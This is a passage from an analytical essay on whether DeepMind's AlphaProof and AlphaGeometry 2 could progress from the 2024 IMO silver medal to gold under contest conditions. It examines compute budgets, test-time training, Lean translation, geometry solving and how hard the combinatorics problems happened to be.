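News of a gold medal, without the solutions, would therefore raise the probability of a creative performance from 5% to no more than about 7%. Burnham expected that in nearly all cases where AlphaProof won gold, it would do so because the problems happened to be ones it could solve by persistence. He also thought it could do something new on a harder problem but fail on an easier one, and perhaps miss the gold medal. He would consider that almost as significant as doing something new and winning gold.

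Burnham's main evidence was AlphaProof's solution to 2024 P6. Students usually start such a problem by proving general facts about the function, such as that it never takes the same value twice, and then build on them. AlphaProof instead applied the given condition again and again, which produced a long analysis of separate cases. Burnham found that none of the seven solutions in the organizers' guide for markers looked like AlphaProof's. In *AlphaProof and the IMO*, he called AlphaProof's solution "a complete grind". He suspected that most mathematicians would consider this style of reasoning a dead end for interesting problems.

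Burnham had a higher opinion of AlphaProof's solution to 2024 P2. That problem asks for which positive whole numbers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as n grows. The only answer is a = b = 1. The key step is to consider remainders after division by ab + 1, and the rest is mostly careful algebra. AlphaProof found that step, and its argument was close to the official solution that Burnham liked best.

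The same proof looked absurd to some Lean users. Floris van Doorn noted in Wieser's thread that it opens with an induction on the number 12, before introducing any variables, and then proves everything of substance in the base case. He was amazed that a system taking such "stupid steps" could still reach a solution. But the strange code is a poor way to judge the idea, because the underlying mathematics was much the same as a person's. In 2024 P6 the mathematics itself was different, which makes it the stronger example for Burnham's case.

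Burnham's approach requires someone to judge whether a solution is creative, and he admitted that a grinding solution has "a bit of a 'know it when you see it' character". He proposed comparing AI solutions with the organizers' guide, because the organizers try hard to find every approach. He expected a proof missing from the guide to be uninteresting. But an original proof would be missing too, so the comparison can only show which solutions deserve a closer look.

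Kim Morrison argued in Wieser's thread that grinding can be useful in research, where mathematicians often guess that a smaller statement is true and would help with a larger problem. A program that could confirm the guess would be "incredibly useful", Morrison wrote, even if nobody could understand its proof. Gowers's praise for a "non-obvious construction" suggests that the 2024 solutions involved more than persistence.

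The idea that medals measure machines badly was older than AlphaProof. In 2022 Christiano wrote that solving the hardest problems goes with winning gold among people, but that for machines the connection "looks quite noisy". A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, who had served on the jury of a harder contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, gave the 2015 IMO as an example. Its five easiest problems were two geometry problems that a program could solve by calculation, an easy combinatorics problem, a Diophantine equation and a functional equation. A specialized program might have solved all five for

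5 × 7 = 35 points

without coming anywhere near the sixth, a combinatorics problem. According to this commenter, the juries that choose the problems do not worry about solutions by brute calculation if a good student would need more than a few hours to carry them out. A computer has no such difficulty.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and an IMO gold medallist, said after the 2025 contest that what AI can do depends on how people test it, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Like Burnham's point about the choice of problems, Tao's point about test conditions is a reason not to treat a machine's medal like a student's.

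Burnham's 70% is not directly comparable with a market price. He assumed that DeepMind would release a result, and he did not consider the running time particularly relevant, since engineers can usually speed up a system once it works. Manifold's traders had to allow for both. If Burnham was right about AlphaProof and no other system had a chance, the market's 45% in early July would imply a probability of

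0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 64%

that DeepMind would enter, keep to the time limit and publish.

### Where the readings part

People disagreed about how much the time mattered partly because they were forecasting different things. Burnham wanted to know whether a system could solve the problems at all, so the three days hardly mattered to him, but people betting on a gold under contest conditions had to take them into account.

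People argued less about human help after Gowers confirmed that AlphaProof had found its own answers. Burnham thought the manual translation into Lean hardly detracted from the result, but he gave little weight to the geometry because a specialized program had done it. Buzzard still worried in June 2025 that a company could try several translations of a problem and keep whichever one its system handled best.

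People disagreed most about combinatorics. Optimists expected more training to be enough to solve a fifth problem. Christiano's estimate implied that a system without new abilities would need an unusually favorable set of problems. Most of the debate assumed that the next system to try would resemble AlphaProof.

The score alone would not be enough to tell what a gold meant. Christiano and Burnham both thought that a machine could win a medal because of a lucky set of problems. Christiano said that a gold without the hardest problems would still move him towards expecting powerful AI sooner, though by less than a gold that included them, but Burnham wanted to read the solutions before he changed his mind at all.

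## Whether three days of computing could become nine hours

AlphaProof worked for two to three days on each of the three problems it solved in 2024, so it would have needed to run about 11 to 16 times as fast to solve any of them within one four-and-a-half-hour session. Whether DeepMind could manage that by July 2025 depended on what the program did during those days and how much of that work could be split among more chips.

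### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

People usually write Lean proofs with tactics, which are short commands that each carry out one step of the argument. After each tactic, Lean displays the facts established so far and the goals that remain.

Hubert and colleagues give an example of a tactic familiar from Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. For a given whole number n, the tactic introduces p, the smallest factor of n! + 1 other than 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The proof must then show that p is prime and larger than n. The hard part is thinking of n! + 1, and these remaining steps are easy. The smallest factor above 1 of any number is prime, and p must be larger than n because dividing n! + 1 by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1.

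AlphaProof uses a neural network with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The network takes Lean's display as input and produces a list of promising tactics and an estimate of how many steps the proof still needs.

A tree search then tries the proposed tactics in Lean. The search discards any that Lean rejects and merges those that lead to the same position. Each remaining tactic starts a branch, from which the network can propose further tactics. To choose which branch to extend, the search gives each tactic a score. In slightly simplified form, the score is

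Q + c × π × √N / (n + 1).

Q is higher when the proof seems to need fewer further steps after this tactic, and π is the network's initial preference for it. N is the number of times the search has tried any tactic from this position, n is the number of times it has tried this tactic, and c sets the weight of the second term.

Dividing by n + 1 stops the search from spending all its time on one tactic. Suppose it has tried one tactic 99 times and another once, so N is 100. The second term is then 0.1 × c × π for the first tactic and 5 × c × π for the other. The search will return to the less-tried tactic unless the network gave it a very low preference or the first tactic looks much better.

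When a tactic leaves several goals, as in the prime number example, AlphaProof has to prove all of them, and the search favours the one that looks hardest. AlphaProof can keep every branch open until it finds a proof or a disproof, or runs out of computing budget, whereas a chess program has to commit to a move before the game can continue. Several independent searches can also run side by side, so this part of the work is easy to divide among chips.

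### Training on a single problem

AlphaProof found all three of its 2024 solutions through test-time reinforcement learning, which means training further on variants of the problem it is trying to solve. *AlphaProof and the IMO* compares this to a person who gets stuck and tries a slightly different problem. It also reports that Thomas Hubert suggested in a talk that this step was crucial.

Google's language model Gemini first writes variants of the problem in Lean. Hubert and colleagues prompted it with examples from 791 pairs of problems and variants. The examples show how to simplify a problem, generalize it, propose an intermediate result or find an analogy. Ordinary software adds more variants by systematically changing the problem's assumptions or its goal. The most promising variants then serve as starting points for new ones, for up to 15 rounds. After removing duplicates and statements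 that are not valid Lean, the team had hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem.

A copy of AlphaProof's network then tries to prove or disprove the original problem and its variants. The copy trains only on the successful attempts, so it gets better at the kinds of steps this problem needs, and later attempts use the improved version. AlphaProof stops working on the problem when it proves the original statement.

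AlphaProof also had to find the answers to 2024 P1, P2 and P6 before it could prove them. Gemini generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. This eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to P1 and 98% of those to P2, but only 7% of those to P6. With enough chips, the ten-minute searches could all run at once and take up little of a session. But for a problem like 2024 P6, most of the wrong answers would remain, and any computing spent on them would leave less for the right one.

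### What more computing bought

Hubert and colleagues measured how AlphaProof's success depended on its computing budget. They tested it on 258 past non-geometry IMO problems that experts had translated into Lean. They measured the budget in TPU-days. One TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, running for one day.

The table gives their solve rates and the number of chips needed to use up each budget in a four-and-a-half-hour session. The chip numbers come from simple division and hold only if the chips can share the work perfectly.

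| Average budget per problem | Method | Problems solved | Chips for one problem | Chips for three problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 33.2% | 1 | 1 |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 43.7% | 3 | 8 |
| 50 TPU-days | Test-time training | 53.9% | About 270 | 800 |
| 500 TPU-days | Test-time training | 58.3% | About 2,670 | 8,000 |

Two minutes on one TPU were enough to solve a third of the problems. Increasing the budget 360-fold, to 12 TPU-hours, raised the share solved by 10.5 percentage points. Test-time training with 50 TPU-days per problem added another 10.2 points, and increasing that computing tenfold added only 4.4 more.

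Searching for 12 TPU-hours would fit easily into a session, since eight chips could handle three problems. But a team that stopped there would have lost

(58.3 − 43.7) / 58.3 ≈ 25%

of the problems that AlphaProof solved with the largest budget, or about 38 out of 150. DeepMind's systems had been one solution short of gold in 2024, so they could not afford a loss on that scale.

The effect of more computing depended on how hard the problems were. On mostly easier school competition problems, AlphaProof solved 96.3% with two TPU-minutes each, which left little to gain. On 189 problems from the Putnam, a difficult contest for undergraduates, its success rate rose from 27.9% with two TPU-minutes to 56.1% with 500 TPU-days. The last tenfold increase in computing added 10.6 percentage points, more than twice as much as on the IMO problems. More than half of the IMO problems that remained unsolved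 were in combinatorics.

### Fitting the work into one session

A budget of 500 TPU-days is 500 × 24 = 12,000 TPU-hours. To spend it on one problem in four and a half hours, a company would need

12,000 / 4.5 ≈ 2,670 chips,

and 8,000 chips for three problems at once. Working on the problems one after another would not reduce the total, because each would get only an hour and a half and would need all 8,000 chips during that time. With 50 TPU-days per problem, the same calculation gives about 270 chips for one problem and 800 for three.

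DeepMind had used computing on this scale before. AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, which Hubert and colleagues illustrate as 4,000 chips running for 20 days. One session would require 800 chips at the smaller test-time budget and 8,000 at the larger.

Even at 500 TPU-days each, five non-geometry problems would use a total of 2,500 TPU-days, about 3% of the computing used for the main training. A company that could pay for the training could probably pay for the contest too. It would be harder to have thousands of chips free at the same time and keep them all doing useful work.

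A limit on hours also favours large companies, because it does not restrict how many chips they use. Luigi Massacci, who had advised the AlphaProof team on Lean, noted in Wieser's thread that Google can do far more computing in a given number of hours than a mathematician with a laptop.

The chip numbers are only a lower bound, however, because they assume that 2,670 chips can do in one session what one chip would do in 500 days. In test-time training, many chips can attempt different variants at once, but the network learns from the proofs they find. Each update to the network builds on the one before, so the updates have to happen in order, and extra chips cannot shorten that sequence.

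AlphaProof needed more than 60 hours for some of the 2024 problems. In a 60-hour run, the steps that have to follow one another could take up at most

4.5 / 60 = 7.5%

of the time. If they took more than that, no number of chips would bring the run within a session.

The system also has to generate the variants before the network can train on them, and each round of new variants starts from the results of the previous one. If generating them took an hour, three and a half hours would be left for training, and a 500 TPU-day budget would need about 3,430 chips per problem instead of 2,670. Hubert and colleagues describe these budgets as training compute, so generating the variants may take additional compute.

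The budgets are also averages. AlphaProof stopped working on a problem once it had solved it, so easier problems probably used less than the average and harder ones more. A hard contest problem could therefore need well over 500 TPU-days.

AlphaProof also trained on many of the benchmark problems and their variants together, so what it learned from one problem could help with another. At 500 TPU-days each, 258 problems add up to 129,000 TPU-days, more than the main training used. A contest with only five non-geometry problems would offer much less of this shared training. Using 500 TPU-days on a single new problem might therefore achieve less than the 58.3% solve rate suggests.

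These figures do not show how many chips DeepMind used in July 2024. Hubert and colleagues report how many days each solution took but not how much computing it used, and the contest version of AlphaProof was the one the team had developed by that month with similar methods. If each problem received 500 TPU-days, a run of two to three days would have needed 170 to 250 chips per problem.

### Whether speed was only engineering

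Timothy Gowers saw the long running time as a weakness but expected it to fall. According to Scientific American, he wrote that students with that much time per problem "would undoubtedly have scored higher", and that the times were "likely to come down as efficiency gains are made". In Wieser's thread, Kevin Buzzard asked, with a smile, whether anyone could claim a silver medal after spending three days on one problem. Greg Burnham went further than Gowers in his essay for Epoch AI and treated the speed-up as "mere" engineering.

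AlphaProof's development gives this view some support. Hubert and colleagues found that the fully trained network could solve about 30% of the past IMO problems with only 300 search steps each. Earlier versions could not reach that rate even with vastly more search. Training before the contest can therefore replace some of the computing during it. The contest's time limit does not apply to training, and DeepMind had a year to train a stronger network.

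The team had also used more ordinary programming to speed up AlphaProof. They converted some frequently used Lean tactics into faster code, and some of them then ran six times as fast. AlphaProof already had this improvement, so it doesn't show how much more engineering could achieve. In the Lean thread, a user called Utensil Song guessed from the strange syntax of AlphaProof's proofs that it was choosing from an unnecessarily large range of commands, and that a narrower range would make it more efficient.

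The solve rates also suggest that DeepMind could have cut most of the computing and still solved nearly as many problems. With 50 TPU-days per problem, AlphaProof solved 92% as many of the IMO problems as it did with 500. If the training could fit into a session, 800 chips would have kept most of its benefit. But nobody outside DeepMind could tell whether 50 TPU-days per problem would have been enough for the 2024 problems.

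The Manifold trader who blamed the time limit for a price of only 70% in September 2024 had good reason to worry. Test-time training solved problems that search could not, but it was the slowest part of the system, so shortening it risked losing those solutions.

Later evidence suggests that the speed-up was not easy. In their November 2025 paper, Hubert and colleagues still listed multi-day running times as a limitation and called for more efficient methods. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reported that Lean-based systems from the start-up Harmonic and from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, still needed days at the 2025 contest. Those results do not show what DeepMind could have achieved with its own system, AlphaProof.

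Burnham may well have been right that engineers would eventually make such systems fast. But the markets depended on this happening within a year, and DeepMind might not have wanted to keep developing the system. Burnham himself suggested that the company's silence about AlphaProof could mean further progress was too expensive or not feasible. Traders forecasting July 2025 were right to treat the time limit as a serious obstacle, though a price of 70% does not show how much of the remaining doubt came from it.

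Neither side had the figures to settle the question. Google DeepMind's announcement in July 2024 gave no figures for chips or computing, and even specialists found its description of the method hard to interpret. In Wieser's thread, Jason Rute could not tell whether the three days were spent on one enormous search, many separate searches or further training. Floris van Doorn wondered how much computing DeepMind had used. When another user asked about the search, Wieser referred him to the technical details that the company had promised to release.

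The solve rates and computing budgets did not appear until 12 November 2025, almost four months after the contest people were trying to forecast.

The number of chips needed for a faster run depended on how many the three-day run had used, and that number was missing. Three days is 16 times as long as one session, so if the run had used 200 chips, it would have needed at least 3,200 to finish in time, which is fewer than in the paper's example of the main training. If it had used 5,000, it would have needed at least 80,000. In 2024 a forecaster outside DeepMind could not tell which of these was closer to the truth.

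## Whether human translation and a separate geometry program mattered

Even a much faster AlphaProof would have needed people to translate each problem into Lean and another program to solve the geometry. Several of the forecast questions allowed both kinds of help, so needing that help did not rule out a gold medal in 2025.

### What the translation involved

The first problem of 2024 asks which real numbers α make ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ divisible by n for every positive whole number n. In Wieser's thread, Floris van Doorn guessed that AlphaProof had received roughly this statement:

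```
{α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i in Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋} = _
```

The part in braces is the set of real numbers α with the required property. The symbol ∀ means "for every", the arrow means "implies", ∣ means "divides", and `Finset.Icc 1 n` is the set of whole numbers from 1 to n. The underscore at the end is a blank for the answer. Wieser confirmed that the statement had this form, with safeguards against filling the blank with the wrong type of object.

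The Lean version of 2024 P1 follows the English closely, but other problems are easier to mistranslate. Myers points out in *IMO Lean formalization conventions* that Lean gives 0 for division by zero and for subtracting a natural number from a smaller one. A formula copied symbol by symbol can therefore change its meaning. He warns that mistakes are likely when nobody has checked a statement by writing a full formal solution.

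Hubert and colleagues found such mistakes in two standard collections of formal problems. In one collection, some statements were false and others had contradictory assumptions. Anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions, so a mistake of that kind in a contest would let a program "solve" the problem without doing any of the mathematics.

The answer a program puts in the blank also needs checking. If a problem asks for all numbers with some property, the program could answer "the set of numbers with that property." Lean would accept this because it is true, so Myers says a person has to decide whether the program has actually answered the question.

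The hardest 2024 problem to translate was P5, the snail puzzle. A translator has to define the board, the hidden monsters, a legal path, what the snail learns from a failed attempt, and a strategy that uses what it has learned. DeepMind's experts failed to do this on the first day. It was possible, because before the contest Myers had written Lean statements for every non-geometry problem on the shortlist from which the IMO picks its six. If the contest's time limit had included translation, a day's delay would have left no time to solve the problem, however fast AlphaProof was.

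### Why the judges allowed it

DeepMind consulted Gowers and Myers about the translation. According to Hubert and colleagues, the judges cared more about whether the system could solve the problems once somebody had stated them formally than about whether it could translate English under contest conditions. The team also compared the Lean versions to the translations students receive in their own languages.

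That comparison is generous to DeepMind's systems. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes formalization as much more complicated than translation between human languages. It often means restating the problem in a different form, and sometimes takes problem-solving skill. The paper comes from DeepMind, which had no reason to exaggerate the help its systems received.

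The judges' own reason is stronger. Myers holds that a formal statement should not reveal anything a contestant would have to work out. The Lean version of 2024 P1 meets this standard because it doesn't hint that the answer is the even integers or give any part of the proof.

The wording of a translation can still favour a particular program. Problem 6 in 2024 uses an invented word, "aquaesulian", for the functions it concerns (Chen, *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, 2024). A translator can define such a word before the theorem or put its meaning inside the theorem as an assumption. Google prefers the second method in *The formal-imo benchmark* (2025), and DeepMind used it for AlphaProof in 2024. Myers considers that method artificial and thinks a solver should be able to handle separate definitions.

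He also argues that a competition could become biased if each entrant wrote its own Lean statements. That matters for comparing companies, but it is a weak objection to the silver medal, because moving a definition into the theorem does not by itself make a functional equation easier.

### How well software could translate

DeepMind already had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that translated problems into Lean. It turned about a million ordinary-language problems into some 80 million formal ones for AlphaProof to train on.

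The team started with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated into Lean. The translation program then made its own translations of problems for which a correct Lean version existed, and AlphaProof tried to prove that the two versions were equivalent. When it succeeded, the new translation became a training example. Hubert and colleagues report that all this translation took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than AlphaProof's main training.

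Before the 2024 contest, the team tested the program on 50 representative IMO problems. It submitted one translation of each, after some automatic checks, and Lean experts judged them. The program got 60% right overall, but the rate depended heavily on the subject:

- 81.3% in algebra;
- 76.9% in number theory;
- 33.3% in combinatorics.

These percentages would fit 13 of 16, 10 of 13 and 7 of 21 problems, so the samples were probably small. If the rates applied to the 2024 contest and errors were independent, the chance of translating both algebra problems and the number theory problem correctly would have been

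0.813 × 0.813 × 0.769 ≈ 51%.

The chance of also getting both combinatorics problems right would have been only

0.51 × 0.333 × 0.333 ≈ 6%.

In a side experiment, the program correctly translated Problems 1, 2 and 6 from 2024, the three that AlphaProof solved. AlphaProof's official attempts used the experts' translations, but the experiment suggests that the system could have earned the same score without them.

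DeepMind still had good reason to have people translate the problems. A wrong translation could waste days of computing or produce a proof of the wrong theorem, and someone who understood both the original problem and the translation would have to catch the error. Trying several translations would raise the chance that one was correct, but would not show which one.

Automatic translation may have mattered more in training than in the contest. Most of AlphaProof's practice problems came from the translation program, which was much less reliable in combinatorics, so AlphaProof may have practised on fewer correctly translated combinatorics problems. It could still practise on a wrong translation by trying to prove or disprove it, but the resulting problem might be trivial or unlike anything at the IMO. It is unclear how much this contributed to the two failures in 2024.

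### Who found the answers

Some readers of the announcement suspected that people had given AlphaProof the answers. The published Lean theorem for 2024 P6 includes the number 2, which contestants had to find for themselves. Heather Macbeth asked about this in Wieser's thread within half an hour of the announcement. Kevin Buzzard replied that the system had found the answers, and added, "Otherwise I would have been ripping the claim to shreds".

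Hubert and colleagues explain in the technical paper that the experts left the answers blank, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could also run Python code, generated 500 candidates for each. The number 2 was one of these candidates, and it appears in the published theorem because AlphaProof proved that version.

AlphaProof's quick refutations eliminated almost every wrong candidate for 2024 P1 and P2, but only 7% of those for P6. If nearly all 500 candidates for each problem were wrong, about 5 wrong ones remained for P1, 10 for P2 and 465 for P6. Many were equivalent, so there were fewer distinct answers to consider.

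The mathematics explains much of the difference. For 2024 P1, a single counterexample can rule out a wrong guess. For example, α = 1 rules out "all integers".

Problem 6 in 2024 was to find the smallest upper limit on a number of values. If Gemini guesses 3, AlphaProof can't refute the guess by finding a function that exceeds the limit, because none exists. It would have to prove that a limit of 2 is enough, which is the hard half of the original problem. Any guess above 2 has the same difficulty.

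DeepMind gave the judges one proof for each solved problem rather than 500 answers, which a student could not have handed in. The system sorted its guesses itself. Students also make private guesses from small cases before attempting a proof. The large number of guesses is therefore a poor reason to discount the result, though it means a general language model was already doing part of a contestant's work.

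### How AlphaGeometry 2 works

DeepMind used a separate program for geometry because Lean's main library lacked many of the necessary definitions. Hubert and colleagues mention gaps in its coverage of congruence and incircles. An incircle is the circle inside a triangle that touches all three sides, and it is central to 2024 P4. The gaps made it impractical even to state many Olympiad geometry problems in Lean, so AlphaProof's ability to solve them remained largely untested.

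AlphaGeometry 2 has its own formal language for facts such as "these three points lie on a line" or "these two angles are equal". Its symbolic engine starts with the facts in the problem and applies fixed rules to derive new ones until it can derive no more. If the goal is among the derived facts, the engine has solved the problem.

Many problems also need a point that the statement does not mention. The language model suggests one or more extra points, and the engine runs again with them added. Chervonyi and colleagues ran several of these searches at once, with different language models and settings. Some tried many suggestions for a few rounds, while others tried fewer suggestions for more rounds.

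If an extra point doesn't solve the problem but lets the engine prove something new about the original diagram, the program saves that fact where all the searches can use it. It does not share facts about the extra point, because the other searches may not include that point. All the searches stop when one reaches the goal.

Solving Problem 4 of the 2024 Olympiad required adding only one point to the diagram. In triangle ABC, the incircle has centre I, and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. The line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P. X and Y are points on the line BC defined by tangents to the incircle. The task is to prove that ∠KIL and ∠YPX add up to 180°.

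AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E on the line BI so that ∠AEB is a right angle. E then lies on the circle with diameter AB, so the centre of that circle, L, is equally far from A, B and E. This connects L to the line BI and produces several pairs of similar triangles. The engine can use these to show that the line AI splits ∠KIL into two angles equal to those at X and Y in triangle XPY. Since the angles of that triangle add up to 180°, ∠KIL and ∠XPY also add up to 180°, as the problem required.

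According to Chervonyi and colleagues, a contestant would typically have used trigonometry, complex numbers or another method of calculation. AlphaGeometry 2 found its proof by simple deduction in 19 seconds.

### How secure the geometry was

AlphaGeometry 2's quick solution to 2024 P4 was in line with its results on other IMO geometry problems. Chervonyi and colleagues rewrote the 45 geometry problems from the IMOs of 2000 to 2024 as 50 formal problems, splitting some in two. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42, or 84%. Six of the eight it missed involved things its formal language could not express, such as inequalities or a variable number of points. It solved 95% of the other 44.

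Other researchers had made rapid progress in geometry. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, combined rule-based deduction with a classical technique that turns geometry into polynomial equations. Without any language model, this combination came within four problems of the first AlphaGeometry on a set of 30. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) introduced HAGeo, a program that uses rules of thumb to choose which extra points to add to a diagram.

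The table compares their results. A dash means that the papers give no figure.

| Solver | Set of 30 problems | Set of 50 problems |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry 2's symbolic engine alone | 15 | 16 |
| Wu's method with rule-based deduction | 21 | – |
| First AlphaGeometry | 25 | 27 |
| Deduction with randomly chosen extra points | 25 | – |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| HAGeo | 28 | – |
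| AlphaGeometry 2 | 30 | 42 |

Adding points at random worked as well as the first AlphaGeometry on the set of 30 problems. The engine can check so many possibilities that it often doesn't need a clever suggestion of which point to add. HAGeo also solved the geometry problems from 2024 and 2025 in under 20 seconds each. The HAGeo results came too late for forecasters to use, but Sinha and colleagues published theirs three months before the silver medal.

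AlphaGeometry 2's 84% success rate on past IMO geometry problems may be somewhat optimistic for a new contest, because DeepMind extended the program's language to cover more of those problems. On 30 of the hardest shortlisted problems that never appeared at an IMO, it solved 20. Still, a forecaster could reasonably expect DeepMind to solve a typical geometry problem in 2025. The 25 past contests had 45 geometry problems, an average of 1.8 a year, so the single one in 2024 gave the program fewer chances than usual to earn points.

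### Whether a combined system counts

The argument for counting the combined score is that contestants may use different methods for geometry and algebra, and the judges mark only the solutions. Sending each problem to the right program requires little more than recognizing its subject. Google DeepMind described the entry as a "combined AI system", and a forecaster whose question allowed combined systems had no reason to exclude the geometry points.

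AlphaProof alone, however, would have earned a bronze medal, since its 21 points were one below the silver threshold of 22. The silver medal therefore depended on a program that could do only geometry and could not express every Olympiad geometry problem. A research problem would rarely come with a solver already built for its subject.

AlphaProof's method was probably more capable than its bronze score suggests, because gaps in Lean's library kept it from attempting most Olympiad geometry. Even with a better library, though, it might still have failed to solve 2024 P4. In Chervonyi and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's general-purpose o1 solved none of the 50 geometry problems, so a company without a specialized geometry program could not yet rely on a language model instead.

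The need for human translation was a smaller obstacle to gold. The bet and both Manifold markets allowed formal input, and DeepMind's program could already translate most algebra and number theory problems. The need for translation mattered more for general ability, because a system that depends on Lean experts is little use to someone who can only describe a problem in words.

Geometry systems were also becoming less dependent on human help. Chervonyi and colleagues had Gemini translate each problem five times and then combine the attempts, which produced correct translations of 33 of 44 past problems. They also automated the drawing of diagrams, which people had often needed to help with. At the 2025 contest, the resulting system solved the geometry problem, P2, from its ordinary-language statement in 20 seconds.

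## Combinatorics and the luck of the problem set

At the 2024 IMO, DeepMind's systems solved all four problems in algebra, number theory and geometry, but neither of the two in combinatorics. Their chance of gold in 2025 therefore depended partly on how many combinatorics problems that contest would include and how hard they would be, which nobody could know a year ahead. For 2024, 63 countries proposed 229 problems, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Problems with Solutions* (2024). The Jury voted on the final six on the Saturday before the contest, as a former IMO observer recalls in *Visualising combi, ft. IMO 2024/3* (2024).

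### The two problems AlphaProof missed

2024 P3 is about an infinite sequence of positive whole numbers. The first N numbers can be anything. After that, each number counts how many times the number before it has appeared so far. If the sequence starts with 2, 2, it continues

2, 2, 2, 3, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 3, 2, 5, 1, 4, 2, 6, …

The fourth number is 3 because 2 has appeared three times by then, and the fifth is 1 because 3 has appeared once. From the fifth number on, every second number alternates between 1 and 2, while the numbers in between tend to grow. The task is to prove that, however the sequence starts, either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered terms eventually repeat in a cycle.

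A computer can produce millions of terms in seconds, but no number of terms proves the claim, because the claim covers every possible start and an endless sequence. Both official solutions in the International Mathematical Olympiad's booklet begin by dividing the numbers into groups that are not in the problem statement. The "small" numbers, from 1 to some k, appear infinitely often, while every sufficiently large number appears at most k times. Past a certain point, small and large numbers alternate.

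One of the solutions then records how many times each small number has appeared, and which one came last. The differences between these counts are bounded, so they can take only finitely many values. Those differences and the latest small number determine the next small number. Some combination of the two must eventually recur, and from then on the small numbers repeat.

In 2024 P5, Turbo the snail has to cross a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. Turbo moves one square at a time. When he meets a monster he goes back to the top, but he remembers where it was. Solvers must find the fewest attempts that guarantee he can cross, wherever the monsters are.

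The answer is 3, despite the size of the board. Two attempts are not enough, because a monster could be in the first square Turbo enters in the second row, and on the next attempt another could be in the first square he enters in the third row.

To cross in three attempts, Turbo spends the first walking along the second row until he finds its monster. If the monster is not at either end of the row, Turbo can pass it on the left or the right and return to the monster's column in the third row, where the rest of the column is safe. The third row has only one monster, so at least one of these routes is open.

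If the monster is at one end of the second row, Turbo starts his next attempt beside it and moves down the board in a staircase pattern, alternating one step away from that edge with one step down. If he meets another monster, it is the only one in its row, so on his third attempt he can enter that row on the side nearer the edge, walk back to the edge column and go straight down it.

Neither solution needs much background knowledge. Greg Burnham argues in an essay for Epoch AI that this is typical of combinatorics, which often depends more on creativity than on learned techniques. He saw no way to solve either problem by routine work, and thought contestants had to understand some deeper structure before they could make progress.

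This fits how AlphaProof searches, one Lean command at a time. A proof of 2024 P5 has to describe a whole strategy for the snail before there is anything useful to check, and a proof of 2024 P3 has to introduce the right division into small and large numbers. A search can find such a step only if the network proposes it, and there is no short list of candidates to try.

The difficulty of translating combinatorics into Lean, both for the contest and for practice, may also have contributed.

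The number of students who solved a problem is also an unreliable guide to its difficulty. Only eight students got full marks on 2024 P3, but *Visualising combi, ft. IMO 2024/3* describes solving it in less than an hour without paper and finding it much easier than that number suggests. Burnham notes that the last problem on each day has a reputation for being hard, so many students may sensibly spend their time on the other two.

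### Why 2024 P6 suited search

Although very few students solved 2024 P6, it gave AlphaProof something to work with from the start. The function f in that problem satisfies at least one of two equations for any rational x and y:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y, or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

A solver can substitute any numbers or expressions for x and y. Putting x in place of y turns both equations into the same one:

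f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x).

Another substitution shows that f never takes the same value twice. Suppose that f(a) and f(b) are both equal to t. Putting a and b into the original condition gives two cases:

- f(a + t) = t + b. The previous result gives f(a + t) = a + t, so a = b.
- f(t + b) = a + t. The previous result gives f(b + t) = b + t, so again a = b.

As Burnham observed, a student would build on this fact, whereas AlphaProof kept substituting and splitting the proof into cases.

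Each substitution offers a choice of two equations, so it can double the number of cases. Ten substitutions could produce

2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases,

though many would close at once. A student has to avoid this growth. A program can tolerate far more of it, because every substitution is a legal step and Lean checks the result immediately. 2024 P3 and P5 have no equation to substitute into.

### Success rates by subject

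AlphaProof's results on past problems show the same weakness. After test-time training, it solved the following shares of Hubert and colleagues' 258 past IMO problems:

- 75.7% of 74 number theory problems;
- 72.6% of 107 algebra problems;
- 20.3% of 77 combinatorics problems.

The combinatorics figure probably combines fairly good results on easy problems with very poor results on hard ones. In the 2022 discussion of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano suspected that ordinary software could solve many medium combinatorics problems. He was thinking of problems that can be solved by finding a quantity that only increases or only decreases. The commenter who had served on the Romanian Master of Mathematics jury gave more than a 50% chance that machines could solve P1 and P4 combinatorics problems by 2024.

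Using a respected system of difficulty ratings, Burnham counted at least one hard combinatorics problem in 8 of the last 10 contests. But only 3 of the 10 had two combinatorics problems at least as hard as 2024 P5, which was hard for a middle-position problem. He therefore thought AlphaProof had been a little unlucky in 2024, and a forecaster could reasonably expect fewer hard combinatorics problems in 2025.

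### When four solutions are enough

The system's four complete solutions were worth 28 points. The gold thresholds in the table are from the IMO's results page, and the average scores come from the percentages on that page.

| Year | Gold threshold | Average score | Full solutions needed for gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 26 | 13.0 | 4 |
| 2016 | 29 | 14.8 | 5 |
| 2017 | 25 | 14.6 | 4 |
| 2018 | 31 | 15.5 | 5 |
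| 2019 | 31 | 15.9 | 5 |
| 2020 | 31 | 15.5 | 5 |
| 2021 | 24 | 11.6 | 4 |
| 2022 | 34 | 20.3 | 5 |
| 2023 | 32 | 17.7 | 5 |
| 2024 | 29 | 16.0 | 5 |

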